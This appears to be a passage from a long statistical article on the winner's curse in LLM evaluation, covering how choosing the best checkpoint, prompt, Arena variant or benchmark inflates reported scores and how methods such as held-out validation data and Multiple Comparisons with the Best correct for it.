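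A developer with 10,000 items may still reasonably worry less than one with 500. When the candidates are tied, the reported gain is too high by 0.3 points on average with 10,000 items, compared with 1.5 points with 500, and an error of 0.3 points will seldom change which model someone chooses. A larger benchmark therefore makes the reported gain more accurate, but when the candidates are nearly tied, it doesn't bring the interval's actual coverage any closer to the stated 95%.

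## How large the effect is for real checkpoints and prompts

The formulas for tied candidates depend on a correlation and on the number of close competitors, both of which vary between training runs. Researchers have also measured the overstatement directly and found values from almost zero to more than 20 points.

### Fine-tuned checkpoints on two halves of a test

Chang and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements for checkpoints. They studied supervised fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on example answers. Their 75 runs covered 24 configurations, each a combination of model, task and training settings. Most configurations had three runs that differed only in random seed. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families and had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Sixty runs trained a model on mathematics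 and 15 on commonsense questions.

Each run saved a checkpoint every 25 steps and at the end, which gave 10, 11 or 31 candidates. In the median run, the best checkpoint scored 3.5 points higher than the worst, so choosing well seems worthwhile. To find out how much of that variation a team could use, Chang and colleagues ran a four-step test:

1. Split the test items at random into two halves.
2. Pick the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the first half.
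3. Compute its gain over the final checkpoint on that half.
4. Compute the same checkpoint's gain over the final one on the other half.

They also swapped the halves and averaged over 200 random splits of each run. The table gives the average gains in points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Selection rule | Gain on the half that chose | Gain on the other half | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | +1.33 (0.92 to 1.80) | +0.05 (−0.22 to 0.34) | 1.29 (1.01 to 1.59) |
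| Checkpoint agreement | +0.28 (0.08 to 0.51) | −0.03 (−0.21 to 0.17) | 0.31 (0.22 to 0.41) |

A team that used the same items to choose a checkpoint and measure its gain would have reported an average gain of 1.33 points, nearly all of it due to luck. The agreement rule picks the checkpoint whose answers most often match the most common answer among all the checkpoints. Because the rule doesn't use the correct answers, it is less likely to favor a checkpoint that scored well by luck, and it overstates the gain by about a quarter as much.

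They also report that the top-scoring checkpoint beat the final one by 0.97 points on the full test sets, which supports the conclusion that the apparent gain was mostly luck. Doubling the number of items should divide a gain due only to luck by √2, which would reduce 1.33 points to 0.94.

The size of the effect also agrees with the formula for tied checkpoints. Half of GSM8K, the school-mathematics test used in most of these runs, has about 660 items. On a test of that size, eleven equally good checkpoints with an accuracy of 70% and a correlation of 0.8 would produce an average overstatement of 1.3 points. The accuracy and correlation are assumed, so the close match is partly a coincidence, but it suggests that late fine-tuning checkpoints can reasonably be treated as nearly tied.

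Chang and colleagues did not measure the coverage of intervals for individual gains, but we can estimate it from the same formula. The final checkpoint is now both the baseline and one of the candidates. If all pairs of checkpoints have the same correlation, the gains over the final one always have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, whatever the correlation between the scores. With 11 tied checkpoints, the naive 95% interval for the winner's gain has coverage of about 86%, and with 31 it has about 75%. (Both figures count a run as a success if the final checkpoint itself wins, since the gain is then zero by definition.)

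### What more validation data buys

A team can remove the overstatement from its reported score by choosing the checkpoint on validation data, which are examples it uses for neither training nor the final test. The choice can still be a poor one. Across 81 runs (the original 75 and six more), choosing by validation accuracy changed test accuracy by −0.01 points compared with keeping the final checkpoint (95% interval −0.27 to +0.24).

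The interval includes zero, but it also allows an average benefit of about a quarter of a point, so it doesn't prove that selection is useless. The results also varied between configurations. In a related analysis of 60 mathematics runs, the average gain from selection on the full validation set was positive in 9 of the 19 configurations and negative in 10.

For the same 60 runs, the next table shows how the size of the validation set affects the average gain over the final checkpoint, in points, on separate test items.

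| Validation examples | Highest validation accuracy | Checkpoint agreement | Lowest validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | −0.31 | −0.14 | −0.75 |
| 64 | −0.26 | −0.07 | −0.74 |
| 128 | −0.17 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| 256 | −0.07 | +0.09 | −0.69 |
| 305 to 313 | +0.01 | +0.15 | −0.70 |

Picking the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on 32 validation examples gave slightly worse results on average than always using the final checkpoint. Selecting on the full validation set instead improved the results by 0.32 points (interval 0.10 to 0.56), which was only enough to match the final checkpoint.

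Selecting checkpoints by validation loss did worse at every size, and more data hardly helped. Loss measures how much probability a model gives to each word of a reference answer, while accuracy depends only on whether the model reaches the right result, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss may not be the most accurate. On the full set, selecting by accuracy beat selecting by loss by 0.71 points but gained almost nothing over using the final checkpoint.

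Chang and colleagues had designed these analyses after the runs were complete, so they repeated the validation experiment on 12 new commonsense runs with a procedure fixed before training. They increased the validation set from 32 to 1,024 questions and tested the chosen checkpoints on 4,000 others. The accuracy rule improved by 0.87 points. Its checkpoints scored 1.05 points higher than those chosen by validation loss, but only 0.09 points higher than the final checkpoint, with an interval from −0.06 to +0.22. They also used 1,024 distinct GSM8K questions to choose among the checkpoints of 12 existing runs. The gain over the final checkpoint rose from −0.06 to +0.35 points, but its interval ran from −0.36 to +1.34.

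These results apply to a narrow kind of training. The models were small by current standards, the main training sets had only about 2,700 examples, and each model always gave its most probable answer, which removes the noise from random sampling. The learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, fell steadily toward zero. This probably helped the final checkpoint, because late steps changed the model little. In a run that becomes unstable or trains for too long, an earlier checkpoint could be much better than the final one. The intervals come from resampling configurations, so they mainly show how the average might change with a different mix of models and tasks.

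### Prompts and the effective number of candidates

A team can write a hundred prompts far more cheaply than it can train a hundred models. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) measures the effect of reporting the best prompt's score. The experiments recorded which items two small models answered correctly with each prompt, then repeatedly drew smaller sets of prompts and items from these records. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2), sentences as subjective or objective (Subj), and news stories by topic (AG News).

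The overstatement grew with the number of prompts and shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of items. It reached 8.8 points on Subj with 100 prompts and 100 items. By the same rule, it would still be about 6.2 points with 200 items.

Many prompts in such a pool are near-copies that succeed and fail on the same items. The effective number of candidates describes how many independent ones the pool is worth. One way to estimate it is the participation ratio, which needs only the correlations between the candidates' item scores:

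N_eff = K² / Σ r_jk²

K is the number of candidates, and the sum covers every pair, including each candidate paired with itself. If the candidates are uncorrelated, the sum is K and the effective number is K. If they are identical, the sum is K² and the effective number is 1. For 100 prompts with pairwise correlations of 0.5, the effective number is 10,000 / 2,575, or about 3.9.

In the experiments, pools of 105 to 111 prompts behaved like roughly 1.5 to 3.5 independent draws by this kind of measure. Such small numbers are hard to reconcile with an overstatement of 8.8 points. With 100 items and an accuracy near 50%, one score has a standard error of 5 points, so picking the best score from three or four independent prompts of equal quality would overstate the accuracy by only about 4 to 5 points.

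The formula for tied candidates suggests an explanation. Picking the best of 100 prompts whose scores have a common correlation of 0.5 overstates its score by 2.51 × √0.5, or 1.77 standard errors. That is 8.9 points here, close to the measured value, and equals the overstatement from about 16 independent prompts. The effective number of prompts in this pool is therefore 3.9 by the participation ratio but 16 by the size of the overstatement. The participation ratio measures how similar the candidates are, but even a modest amount of independent noise can produce a large overstatement when the highest of 100 scores is selected.

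An evaluator who wants to predict the overstatement can use a second method, moment matching, which works backward from the measured gap:

1. Choose the winner on half of the items and measure how far its score drops on the other half.
2. Divide the average drop over many random splits by the standard error of a single score on half of the items.
3. Find the number of independent candidates whose expected largest error, m_K, equals the result.

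For ten tied checkpoints with a correlation of 0.8, the second step gives about 0.69. This is between the values of m_K for two and three candidates (0.56 and 0.85), so luck adds about as much to the best of these ten checkpoints as it would to the best of two or three independent ones. The preprint also used a form of moment matching, which gave counts about as low as those from the participation ratio. The calculation for Subj gives 16, so these counts evidently depend on how the analyst measures the luck in one score. A report that cites an effective number should therefore state the method.

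The effective number of prompts also varied with their source. It was 2% to 4% of the actual number for prompts written by a language model, and 14% to 24% for handwritten prompts and for paraphrases or mutations of existing ones. Group size may explain some of this difference. Even when prompts are equally similar, with a common correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 31% of the actual number for ten prompts and 4% for a hundred.

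### Searches that reuse the same items

Prompt-search programs make the problem worse because they reuse the same items every round. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how the overstatement builds up during a search. In each round, a model read its current instruction and four examples of failures, then wrote four new versions. The program adopted the best version if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of selection items. Hu and Tang compared the scores on the selection items with accuracy on 600 separate items.

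They fixed their main hypotheses before the confirmatory runs, which covered four combinations of model and task with eight runs each. When the program had only 16 selection items, its final score was between 13 and 20 points higher than the accuracy on separate items. With 256, the excess was between 1 and 5 points. The next table shows how this excess grew, in points, adjusted for the error in the starting instruction's score.

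| Selection items | Overstatement of a change adopted in the first round | Overstatement after 11 to 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.1 | 13.6 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| 256 | 0.1 | 1.7 |

A formula for a single choice would not account for this growth. An instruction that wins by luck keeps its high score on the reused items, and a later version can replace it only by scoring even higher on those items.

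The overstatement was also large when little real improvement was possible. Hu and Tang gave a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, a starting instruction that already worked well. With 16 selection items, the reported gains were 12.5 points on TREC, which tests sorting questions by type, and 14.1 on Banking77, which tests sorting bank customers' messages by type. On the separate items, accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and did not change on Banking77. With 256 selection items, the reported gain on TREC was 5.4 points and the real gain was 4.3. On Banking77, the reported gain was 3.3 points and the real gain was 1.8.

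Two widely used prompt optimizers showed the same pattern. GEPA revises instructions after examining failures and returns the version with the best validation score. With 16 validation items, the gain estimated from that score was 38.8 points on TREC, while the real gain was 19.2. On Banking77, the estimated gain was 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2. On GSM8K, the estimated gain was 6.2 points, but the program was 0.9 points worse than the original. With 256 items, the estimated and real gains differed by at most 3 points on all three tasks. MIPROv2 chooses from a fixed list of instructions. On Banking77 with 16 items, the gain estimated from its validation scores was 5 points, but its programs were really 1.6 points worse.

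These findings concern the validation score that a user sees when the optimizer finishes. Users can easily mistake that score for a test result, particularly when they have no other labeled data. The findings don't cast doubt on the gains published by GEPA's developers, who report accuracy on separate test sets.

### Noise between checkpoints in pretraining

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training, in which it learns from general text. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) examined how much benchmark scores vary late in this stage. For a model with 1 billion parameters, accuracy on the science test ARC Challenge spanned 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints. If the scores are spread evenly around their center, reporting the best of the 30 instead of a typical one would add about 0.85 points.

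Part of that point could be a real difference, because the range combines two kinds of variation. One checkpoint may be lucky on the particular items, an advantage that vanishes on new ones. Another may be temporarily better, so it would also do better on new items of the same kind. Only the first kind of variation reduces the coverage of an interval for the selected checkpoint. The split-half test can separate the two kinds, which the range alone can't do.

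BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, shows why the second kind still matters. The Allen Institute for AI dropped it from its development tests. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), models usually swung between favoring the more common answer and the less common one. A checkpoint saved while the model favored the more common answer would score well on new BoolQ questions too, and an interval for its accuracy could have good coverage. But the score would be weak evidence of how well the model reads. Adding questions would not help, because the swing affects all of them.

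Heineman and colleagues similarly found that some benchmarks have little sampling error but a lot of variation between checkpoints. They define noise as the standard deviation of the final checkpoints' scores divided by their mean score. To check that this measure doesn't just reflect the peculiarities of a single run, they trained ten models with different random starting values and ten with the training data in different orders. Scores on benchmarks with more noise between checkpoints also varied more between these runs.

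Noise in benchmark scores can be larger than a model's progress between two checkpoints. In *MaP*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) followed a model with 16.3 billion parameters over 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of pretraining. They calculated the rank correlation between checkpoint order and score, which is 1 if every later checkpoint scores higher and about 0 if scores rise and fall at random. It was 0.71 on CMMLU, a Chinese knowledge test, but 0.33 on GSM8K and 0.07 on MATH, a harder mathematics test. On MATH, a later checkpoint was only slightly more likely than not to score higher than an earlier one, so picking the highest score would be an unreliable way to find the most capable model.

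Both groups of researchers recommend averaging across checkpoints instead of picking one. Heineman and colleagues average the scores of the last few checkpoints, as Wang did with the software-repair test. With this method, small models' scores on the 30-task average correctly predicted which of two training datasets would be better for larger models in 71.3% of pairs, up from 68.9%. Wang and colleagues merge the latest four checkpoints into one model by averaging their weights. This raised the rank correlation on 13 of 14 benchmarks, though part of the improvement is automatic because consecutive merged models share most of their checkpoints. A team that commits to releasing the merged model also doesn't have to choose among checkpoints.

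### Reinforcement learning and larger models

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that pass a check, is now a standard way to train reasoning models. Performance can fall as well as rise during a training run. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines this in simulated control tasks and notes that much software returns the final version, which may not be the best. Researchers also often draw learning curves from training data, although earlier work found that this gives more optimistic estimates than separate evaluations.

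Choosing by validation score doesn't always find the best version either. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) compares selection rules on three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and four test sets. With one training dataset, picking the checkpoint with the highest validation reward came first in none of the 12 comparisons. With another, it came first or tied for first in four, and picking the last checkpoint did so in two. The winning rule in each comparison is also chosen as the best of several on a finite test, so counting wins exaggerates how well anyone could identify the best rule in advance.

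In other runs, the choice of checkpoint mattered much less. *AIPO* (2026) trained every method for 200 steps, and accuracy was essentially flat after 100 to 120. It picked checkpoints on validation data, never on the test sets, and used the same rule for its own method and the competitors. On a flat stretch, most checkpoints are nearly tied, so picking the wrong one loses little accuracy, but this is also where picking on the test sets would inflate the winner's score most.

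*Budget Internalization* (2026) directly checks whether a finding depends on the checkpoint. Its experiments trained models under a limit on answer length, in 18 runs covering six conditions and three random seeds. In every run, the trained model did better than the original when it had to answer briefly and worse when it could write at length. This was true of both the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy and the final one, which were the same checkpoint in three runs. The direction of an effect can therefore hold across checkpoints even if its exact size changes.

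These reinforcement learning studies compare rules or check conclusions, but they don't measure how far a winner's score falls on new items. Their tests also tend to be small. AIME, which is often used to test reasoning models, has 30 problems a year. With one answer per problem, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of 8.9 points. If ten checkpoints were equally accurate and their scores had a correlation of 0.8, the highest score would overstate accuracy by about 6 points. Developers usually average many answers to each problem, but this reduces only the prediction noise.

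There is also little evidence for the largest models. Chang and colleagues tested models only up to 14 billion parameters, and Heineman and colleagues only up to 32 billion. The formula for the overstatement doesn't include model size, so there is no reason to expect the effect to disappear in larger models, but size can matter indirectly. A stronger model may answer 95% of a benchmark's items correctly. On 500 items, its standard error is then about 1 point, compared with 2.2 points at 60%, and the best of ten tied checkpoints overstates by 0.7 points instead of 1.5. This reduction is lost if the developer switches to a smaller, harder benchmark because scores are near the maximum.

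### What predicts a large or small overstatement

Real candidates are seldom exactly tied. Hu and Tang allow for this by treating the candidates' true accuracies as draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. For one choice on fresh items, their result simplifies to

average overstatement = m_K × e² / √(s² + e²)

Here e is the part of a score's error that is specific to one candidate, or SE × √(1 − r) in the earlier notation. When s is zero, the formula reduces to the one for tied candidates. When s is much larger than e, real quality determines the winner and the overstatement is small. The following table applies the formula to ten candidates with accuracies near 60% and a correlation of 0.8, with all entries in points.

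| Selection items | True accuracies all equal | True accuracies vary by 1 point (s = 1) | True accuracies vary by 3 points (s = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| 256 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 500 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.1 | less than 0.1 |

The number of items matters most when it is small. With 16 items, the overstatement is more than 7 points even when the real differences between candidates are large, which is why prompt optimizers with tiny validation sets do so badly. With thousands of items, the overstatement is large only if the candidates are very close or the search runs for many rounds.

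A team can estimate e² and s² from its own logs. To estimate e², it takes the variance of the item-by-item difference between two candidates, divides it by twice the number of items, and averages the result over pairs. Subtracting e² from the variance of the candidates' scores gives an estimate of s². If ten checkpoints have scores with a standard deviation of 1.4 points on 500 items, and e is 0.98 points, then s is about 1 point and the expected overstatement is 1.1 points.

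Hu and Tang tested this approach on data from nine settings. They used it to predict what share of the winner's measured lead over the average candidate would remain on other items, and the predictions were off by 0.064 on average. At 16 items, the share that remained ranged from 1% to 51%. When a few rewrites were disastrous, assuming a normal distribution made the scores look more reliable than they were, because those failures increase s without helping anyone choose among the good candidates. An estimate from a single run with few items is also imprecise.

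The formula assumes one choice on fresh items, so it underestimates the overstatement in many long searches. When GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the prediction. The formula also assumes that the team picks the highest value of the score it will report. A rule that uses different information, such as agreement between checkpoints, can produce a much smaller overstatement with the same candidates and items.

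## Choosing which model variants and benchmarks to publish

After testing, a developer decides which results to publish. It can release one model and never mention the others, or run fifty benchmarks and announce five. The calculation is similar to the one for picking a checkpoint, but outsiders usually don't know how many results the developer left out.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case concerns Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between pairs of anonymous models. Its operator, now called Arena, turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses and allows for the strength of its opponents. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

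In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers tested many unreleased variants on the site and published the score of only one. From January to March 2025, they collected 5,864 contests with a script that asked the anonymous models who they were. On the main leaderboard, they attributed 27 private variants to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta's tests came shortly before it released Llama 4. According to the paper's conference abstract, the model the developer then made public took second place.

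The count of 27 Meta variants relies on the models' answers about their own identity, which can be wrong. Some of Arena's own test systems answered that they were ChatGPT, and two of the 27 variants were attributed to Meta on the basis of a single answer each. Another 14 private models never gave an answer that identified their makers. Several members of the research team worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and had its own models on the site. Even so, Arena did not dispute the figure in its reply.

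Pre-release testing was common. By its second anniversary, LMArena, as the site was then called, had run more than 300 pre-release tests and evaluated more than 400 public models.

Meta's entry also differed from the version of Llama 4 that people could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the operator said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a version customized to appeal to human voters. The operator then added the downloadable version as a separate entry. Even a perfect confidence interval for the first score would not have applied to the downloadable version.

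### How much of the best variant's lead is luck

Singh and colleagues simulated a developer whose variants had true scores spread around 1,200. Testing 20 variants raised the highest score by about 50 points. (A summary box in the paper gives about 100 points for only 10 variants, which conflicts with the main text and the appendix.)

Arena replied that the result depended entirely on the spread the researchers chose, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. It estimated the effect of selection at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note, adds that the simulation does not separate real differences between variants from random error in their scores.

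A formula in the appendix of *The Leaderboard Illusion* helps to settle the dispute. It gives a score's standard error after n votes as about 347/√n, or 6.3 points at 3,000 votes. Different voters judge each variant on different prompts, so the errors are nearly independent, unlike those of checkpoints that answer the same items. The highest-scoring of 50 identical variants would overstate its true score by an average of 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, close to Arena's figure.

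When the variants' true scores differ, the formula from Hu and Tang's work on prompt searches separates luck from quality. The next table applies it to 27 variants with 3,000 votes each. The first four columns are in points, and the spread is the standard deviation of the true scores.

| Spread of true scores | Winner's measured lead over the average variant | Real part | Luck | Coverage of the naive interval |
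|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 | 50% |
| 10 | 24 | 17 | 7 | 84% |
| 20 | 42 | 38 | 4 | 92% |

Arena is therefore right that a large lead mostly reflects a better model. Singh and colleagues count the whole lead as bias, but only the part due to luck makes an interval for the released variant miss its true score, and that part shrinks as votes accumulate. Their complaint about unequal access is stronger. With a spread of 20 points, a developer that tests 27 variants can expect to release one that is truly 38 points better than the average variant. An equally skilled developer with one attempt gets no such advantage, so the leaderboard partly measures how many attempts each developer had.

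Singh and colleagues also ran a live test. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model, without telling the operator. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The two confidence intervals overlapped, as Arena objected, and a 17-point gap is unremarkable when each score has a standard error of about 11. But a developer could still have gained four places by publishing only the higher-scoring copy. Two different variants of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably includes a real difference.

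### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to cap the number of variants, for example at three at a time. Arena instead promised to state openly that every developer may test several variants, and to list retired models. It also promised to label a released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes, if the developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel.

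A broader rule followed. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 18, 2025 any model first tested anonymously has carried a "preliminary" tag until it has enough new votes. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still let developers test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a variant during testing. They do not require anyone to disclose how many variants a developer tried.

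How much new votes help depends on whether Arena keeps the old ones. Suppose a developer releases the best of 27 identical variants after 3,000 votes each, and the winner then receives 2,000 more. If Arena pools all 5,000 votes, the average overstatement falls from 13 points to 8 and the coverage of the naive interval rises from 50% to about 71%. If Arena uses only the new votes, the overstatement disappears and coverage returns to 95%. Arena did something similar in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes cast since July 1.

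### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

An outsider who doesn't know how many variants were tested can't correct a score for them, but can work out how many would undermine a claim. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, do this for a model's lead over a fixed rival. They assume the worst case, in which every hidden variant is exactly as good as the rival, and find the largest number of variants for which the observed lead would still be significant at the 5% level. This number depends on how strongly the variants' scores are correlated, so they report it as a curve.

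They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average accuracy on several benchmarks. In the leaderboard's first version, the top model led its rival by 2.61 standard errors. With no assumption about the correlation between variants, that lead would remain statistically significant with up to 11 hidden variants. With correlations like those Yang and Chen measured in public families of models, the limit rises to between 13 and 17. For the lead to remain significant with 27 variants, the number attributed to Meta on the other site, every pair of variants would need a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for quantities estimated from the winner's own data.

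Hidden variants hardly affect most claims on that leaderboard, because most leads are not statistically significant in the first place. Yang and Chen examined 394 cases in which a model ranked just above another developer's model. Only three of the leads were significant even without any correction, and the median lead was 0.17 standard errors.

The correlation between models must also be calculated for the score used to rank them. In one family of five fine-tuned models, tested on MMLU and GSM8K, the correlation was about 0.90 across all items but only 0.46 between the models' average scores. GSM8K supplied 9% of the items but 91% of the average's sampling variance, because a small benchmark gives a noisier score and both benchmarks had equal weight. An analyst who used 0.90 would greatly underestimate the effect of selection.

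### Whether the top-ranked model is the best

Even if every developer submitted only one model, the top model on a leaderboard would still be selected from many. *The Leaderboard Lottery*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, redrew the questions in data modeled on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that the reported winner was truly the best model only 0% to 58% of the time. The paper contrasts this with a nominal 95%, which is a little harsh, since a ranking has no stated confidence level. But the low figures are easy to believe. In the earlier example of ten checkpoints and 500 items, a checkpoint that is truly one point better than the other nine comes first only about 35% of the time.

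The proposed remedy is Multiple Comparisons with the Best, which replaces the single winner with a set of plausible winners. A standard version that uses the bootstrap works as follows:

1. For every pair of models, compute the difference in average score and its paired standard error.
2. Draw a new set of items at random from the observed ones, with replacement, keeping all the models' scores on each item together. Recompute the differences, and repeat this thousands of times.
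3. Take one model, i. In each redrawn set, measure how far each rival's lead over i exceeds that rival's original lead, in standard errors, and record the largest excess. Let c be the value that 95% of these largest excesses stay below.
4. Remove model i if any rival's original lead over it is more than c standard errors. Otherwise keep it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every model. The models that remain form the set.

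No rival has a true lead over the best model, so the procedure removes that model only if chance gives at least one rival a measured lead of more than c standard errors. Step 3 sets c so that this happens at most about 5% of the time, which means the set contains the best model at least about 95% of the time. Wrongly keeping a weaker model makes the set larger but doesn't lower this probability.

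With ten models, 500 items and correlations of 0.8, c is about 2.4, so a model stays in the set unless another model beats it by at least 3.4 points. On the data in *The Leaderboard Lottery*, the 95% sets had their nominal coverage but contained 8 to 35 models. A buyer can reasonably choose among the models in such a set on price or speed.

The bootstrap is less reliable if the analyst applies it directly to ranks. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, found in simulations that bootstrap intervals for a model's rank had coverage of only 66% when some models were truly tied. Their method instead tests each model against every rival, corrects for the number of tests, and counts the significant differences. If 3 of 44 models are significantly better than a given model and 20 are significantly worse, its interval runs from 4th to 24th. These intervals had 98% coverage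 in the same simulations.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) handle ties by drawing fewer items in each resample than the benchmark contains. Random error in the smaller samples then outweighs the accidental gaps between tied models in the original scores. They applied the method to 173 models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Two models tied for first place at 79.2%, which the method lowered to 78.3%. Thirteen models formed the leading group based on 80% rank intervals, so this group isn't directly comparable with the 95% sets.

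The correction of 0.9 points is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the top score on SWE-bench Verified in 2025. The comparison is rough because luck had probably inflated the previous records too. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

### Leaving benchmarks out

A developer can also keep the model fixed and choose which benchmark results to publish. As with checkpoints, the interval for each published gain would be the same whether the developer ran one benchmark or fifty, so it contains no information about the unpublished results.

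Suppose a new model is no better than the old one on any benchmark. Each benchmark has 500 items, and the standard error of each gain is 1.39 points, as in the earlier example. Because the benchmarks have different items, the errors are independent. With K benchmarks, the chance that at least one interval lies entirely above zero is 1 − 0.975^K.

| Benchmarks run | Chance that at least one gain looks significant | Average size of the largest gain | Coverage of that gain's naive interval |
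|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 0 points | 95% |
| 10 | 22% | 2.1 points | 78% |
| 20 | 40% | 2.6 points | 60% |
| 50 | 72% | 3.1 points | 28% |

Separate benchmarks lack the protection that shared items give to checkpoints. The last row is realistic, since Lambert's lecture counted about 50 priority evaluations.

Publishing several favorable results makes the evidence look stronger. If the model has not improved at all and the developer announces the five largest gains from 50 benchmarks, those gains still average 2.4 points. A reader who treats them as five independent measurements would compute an interval from about 1.1 to 3.6 points for the average gain. An interval computed this way excludes zero almost every time.

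### Real differences between benchmarks

So far we have assumed that the gains differ only by chance. In practice, a model may improve at programming and get worse at law, and a developer that announces only the programming result is reporting a real gain.

Suppose the true gains on 20 benchmarks average zero but have a standard deviation of 3 points. The largest measured gain will be about 6.2 points, of which 5.1 are real and 1.1 are luck. The naive interval contains the true gain on that benchmark 89% of the time, so an auditor who repeated the test with new items of the same kind would usually confirm the result. But the interval contains the average gain over all 20 benchmarks only about 1% of the time. Using more items would reduce the luck and narrow the interval, but would not bring it closer to the average.

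Even a single benchmark can hide such differences. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini found that model rankings varied substantially between MMLU subjects. When Yang and Chen redrew whole MMLU subjects instead of single questions, the correlation within their family of five models rose from 0.46 to 0.92, and one of the three significant leads on the Open LLM Leaderboard was no longer significant.

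To judge how a model will do on a different kind of task, a reader needs the results from all the benchmarks, including the disappointing ones. With all 20 gains in the example, the usual 95% interval for the average extends about 1.5 points to each side. An interval for the measured gain on one new benchmark of similar size extends about 7 points. Adding benchmarks narrows the interval for the average but hardly changes the one for a new benchmark, because the real gains still differ from one benchmark to another. Neuhof and Benjamini found the same pattern for ranks, where their intervals for an unseen task did not narrow as they added tasks. Both kinds of interval assume that the benchmarks are a fair sample of the tasks that matter, which isn't true of a list chosen for its large gains.

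### When reporting the highest score is cautious

A developer testing for dangerous capabilities may have good reason to report the highest score across several checkpoints, or snapshots, of a model. An overestimate makes it harder to show that the model can't do something harmful.

Suppose the developer decides that a model needs extra safeguards if its true accuracy on a 100-question test of hazardous biology is at least 50%, and skips them only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies below 50%. With a single snapshot whose true accuracy is exactly 50%, the developer would wrongly skip the safeguards 2.5% of the time. If the developer tests five such snapshots, with a correlation of 0.8 between their scores, and uses the highest score, this error rate falls to about 0.4%.

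The same number would mislead readers in an advertisement. The chance that the interval for the highest score lies entirely above 50% rises from 2.5% to about 6%, so a claim that the model exceeds 50% is wrong more often than the nominal 2.5% of the time. A comparison with an older model with only one tested snapshot would also exaggerate the increase in risk.

Taking the highest score protects only against bad luck in the test. If the developer used weak prompts or withheld useful tools, all five snapshots may score far below what the model could do with better prompts and tools. When a high score is reassuring, as with the share of harmful requests a model refuses, the developer should instead report the lowest score across snapshots, since that is the cautious choice.

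## Intervals from test items that played no part in the choice

The naive interval for the best of several checkpoints misses the true score too often because the luck that helped the checkpoint win also raises its reported score. A team can prevent this by choosing the checkpoint without using the test items on which it reports the score. The ordinary formula then needs no correction, but the team has to fix the checkpoint in advance, obtain extra labeled items for the choice, or set aside part of the benchmark for it.

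### Fixing the checkpoint in advance

The simplest rule is to name the checkpoint before testing, for example the last one of the run. The naive 95% interval then has 95% coverage for that checkpoint's accuracy. The team can use all its items for reporting, so with 500 items the 95% interval for the gain in the earlier example extends 2.7 points on each side of the estimate.

Not choosing among checkpoints gives up whatever gain a good choice would have added. In the fine-tuning runs that Chang and colleagues studied, that gain was close to zero on average, but it could be large in a run that becomes unstable near the end.

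The team also has to keep to the rule. If it tests the last checkpoint, dislikes the score and then looks at earlier ones, it is choosing by score.

### Choosing on separate validation data

A team that wants to choose can do so on validation items and then test only the winner on other items. Suppose the validation items favor checkpoint k. They tell us nothing about whether the reporting items will be lucky for k, so k's interval has the same 95% coverage as if the team had named k in advance. This holds for every k, so the average is also 95%:

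coverage = Σ P(k wins) × P(k's interval contains k's accuracy, given that k wins) = Σ P(k wins) × 0.95 = 0.95

The target is the selected checkpoint's own accuracy, and the coverage guarantee holds both on average over selections and conditional on which checkpoint was selected. In the earlier example, a customer who received the weaker checkpoint B had an interval with only 83% coverage. With separate reporting items, that coverage would be 95%.

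Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) used such a rule in *PRAGREST*. They trained models to understand implied meaning and saved a checkpoint at every training step. To choose one, they generated 100 new questions in each of six categories and discarded any that also appeared in the training data. They chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the remaining questions, and took the later step if there was a tie. The four test benchmarks played no part in the choice.

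The model's own question generator wrote the validation questions, and an untuned copy of the model graded the answers. The rule may therefore have favored checkpoints that scored well with this grader over those best at understanding people. A poor validation set can lead a team to choose a worse checkpoint, but it doesn't bias that checkpoint's score on the test items.

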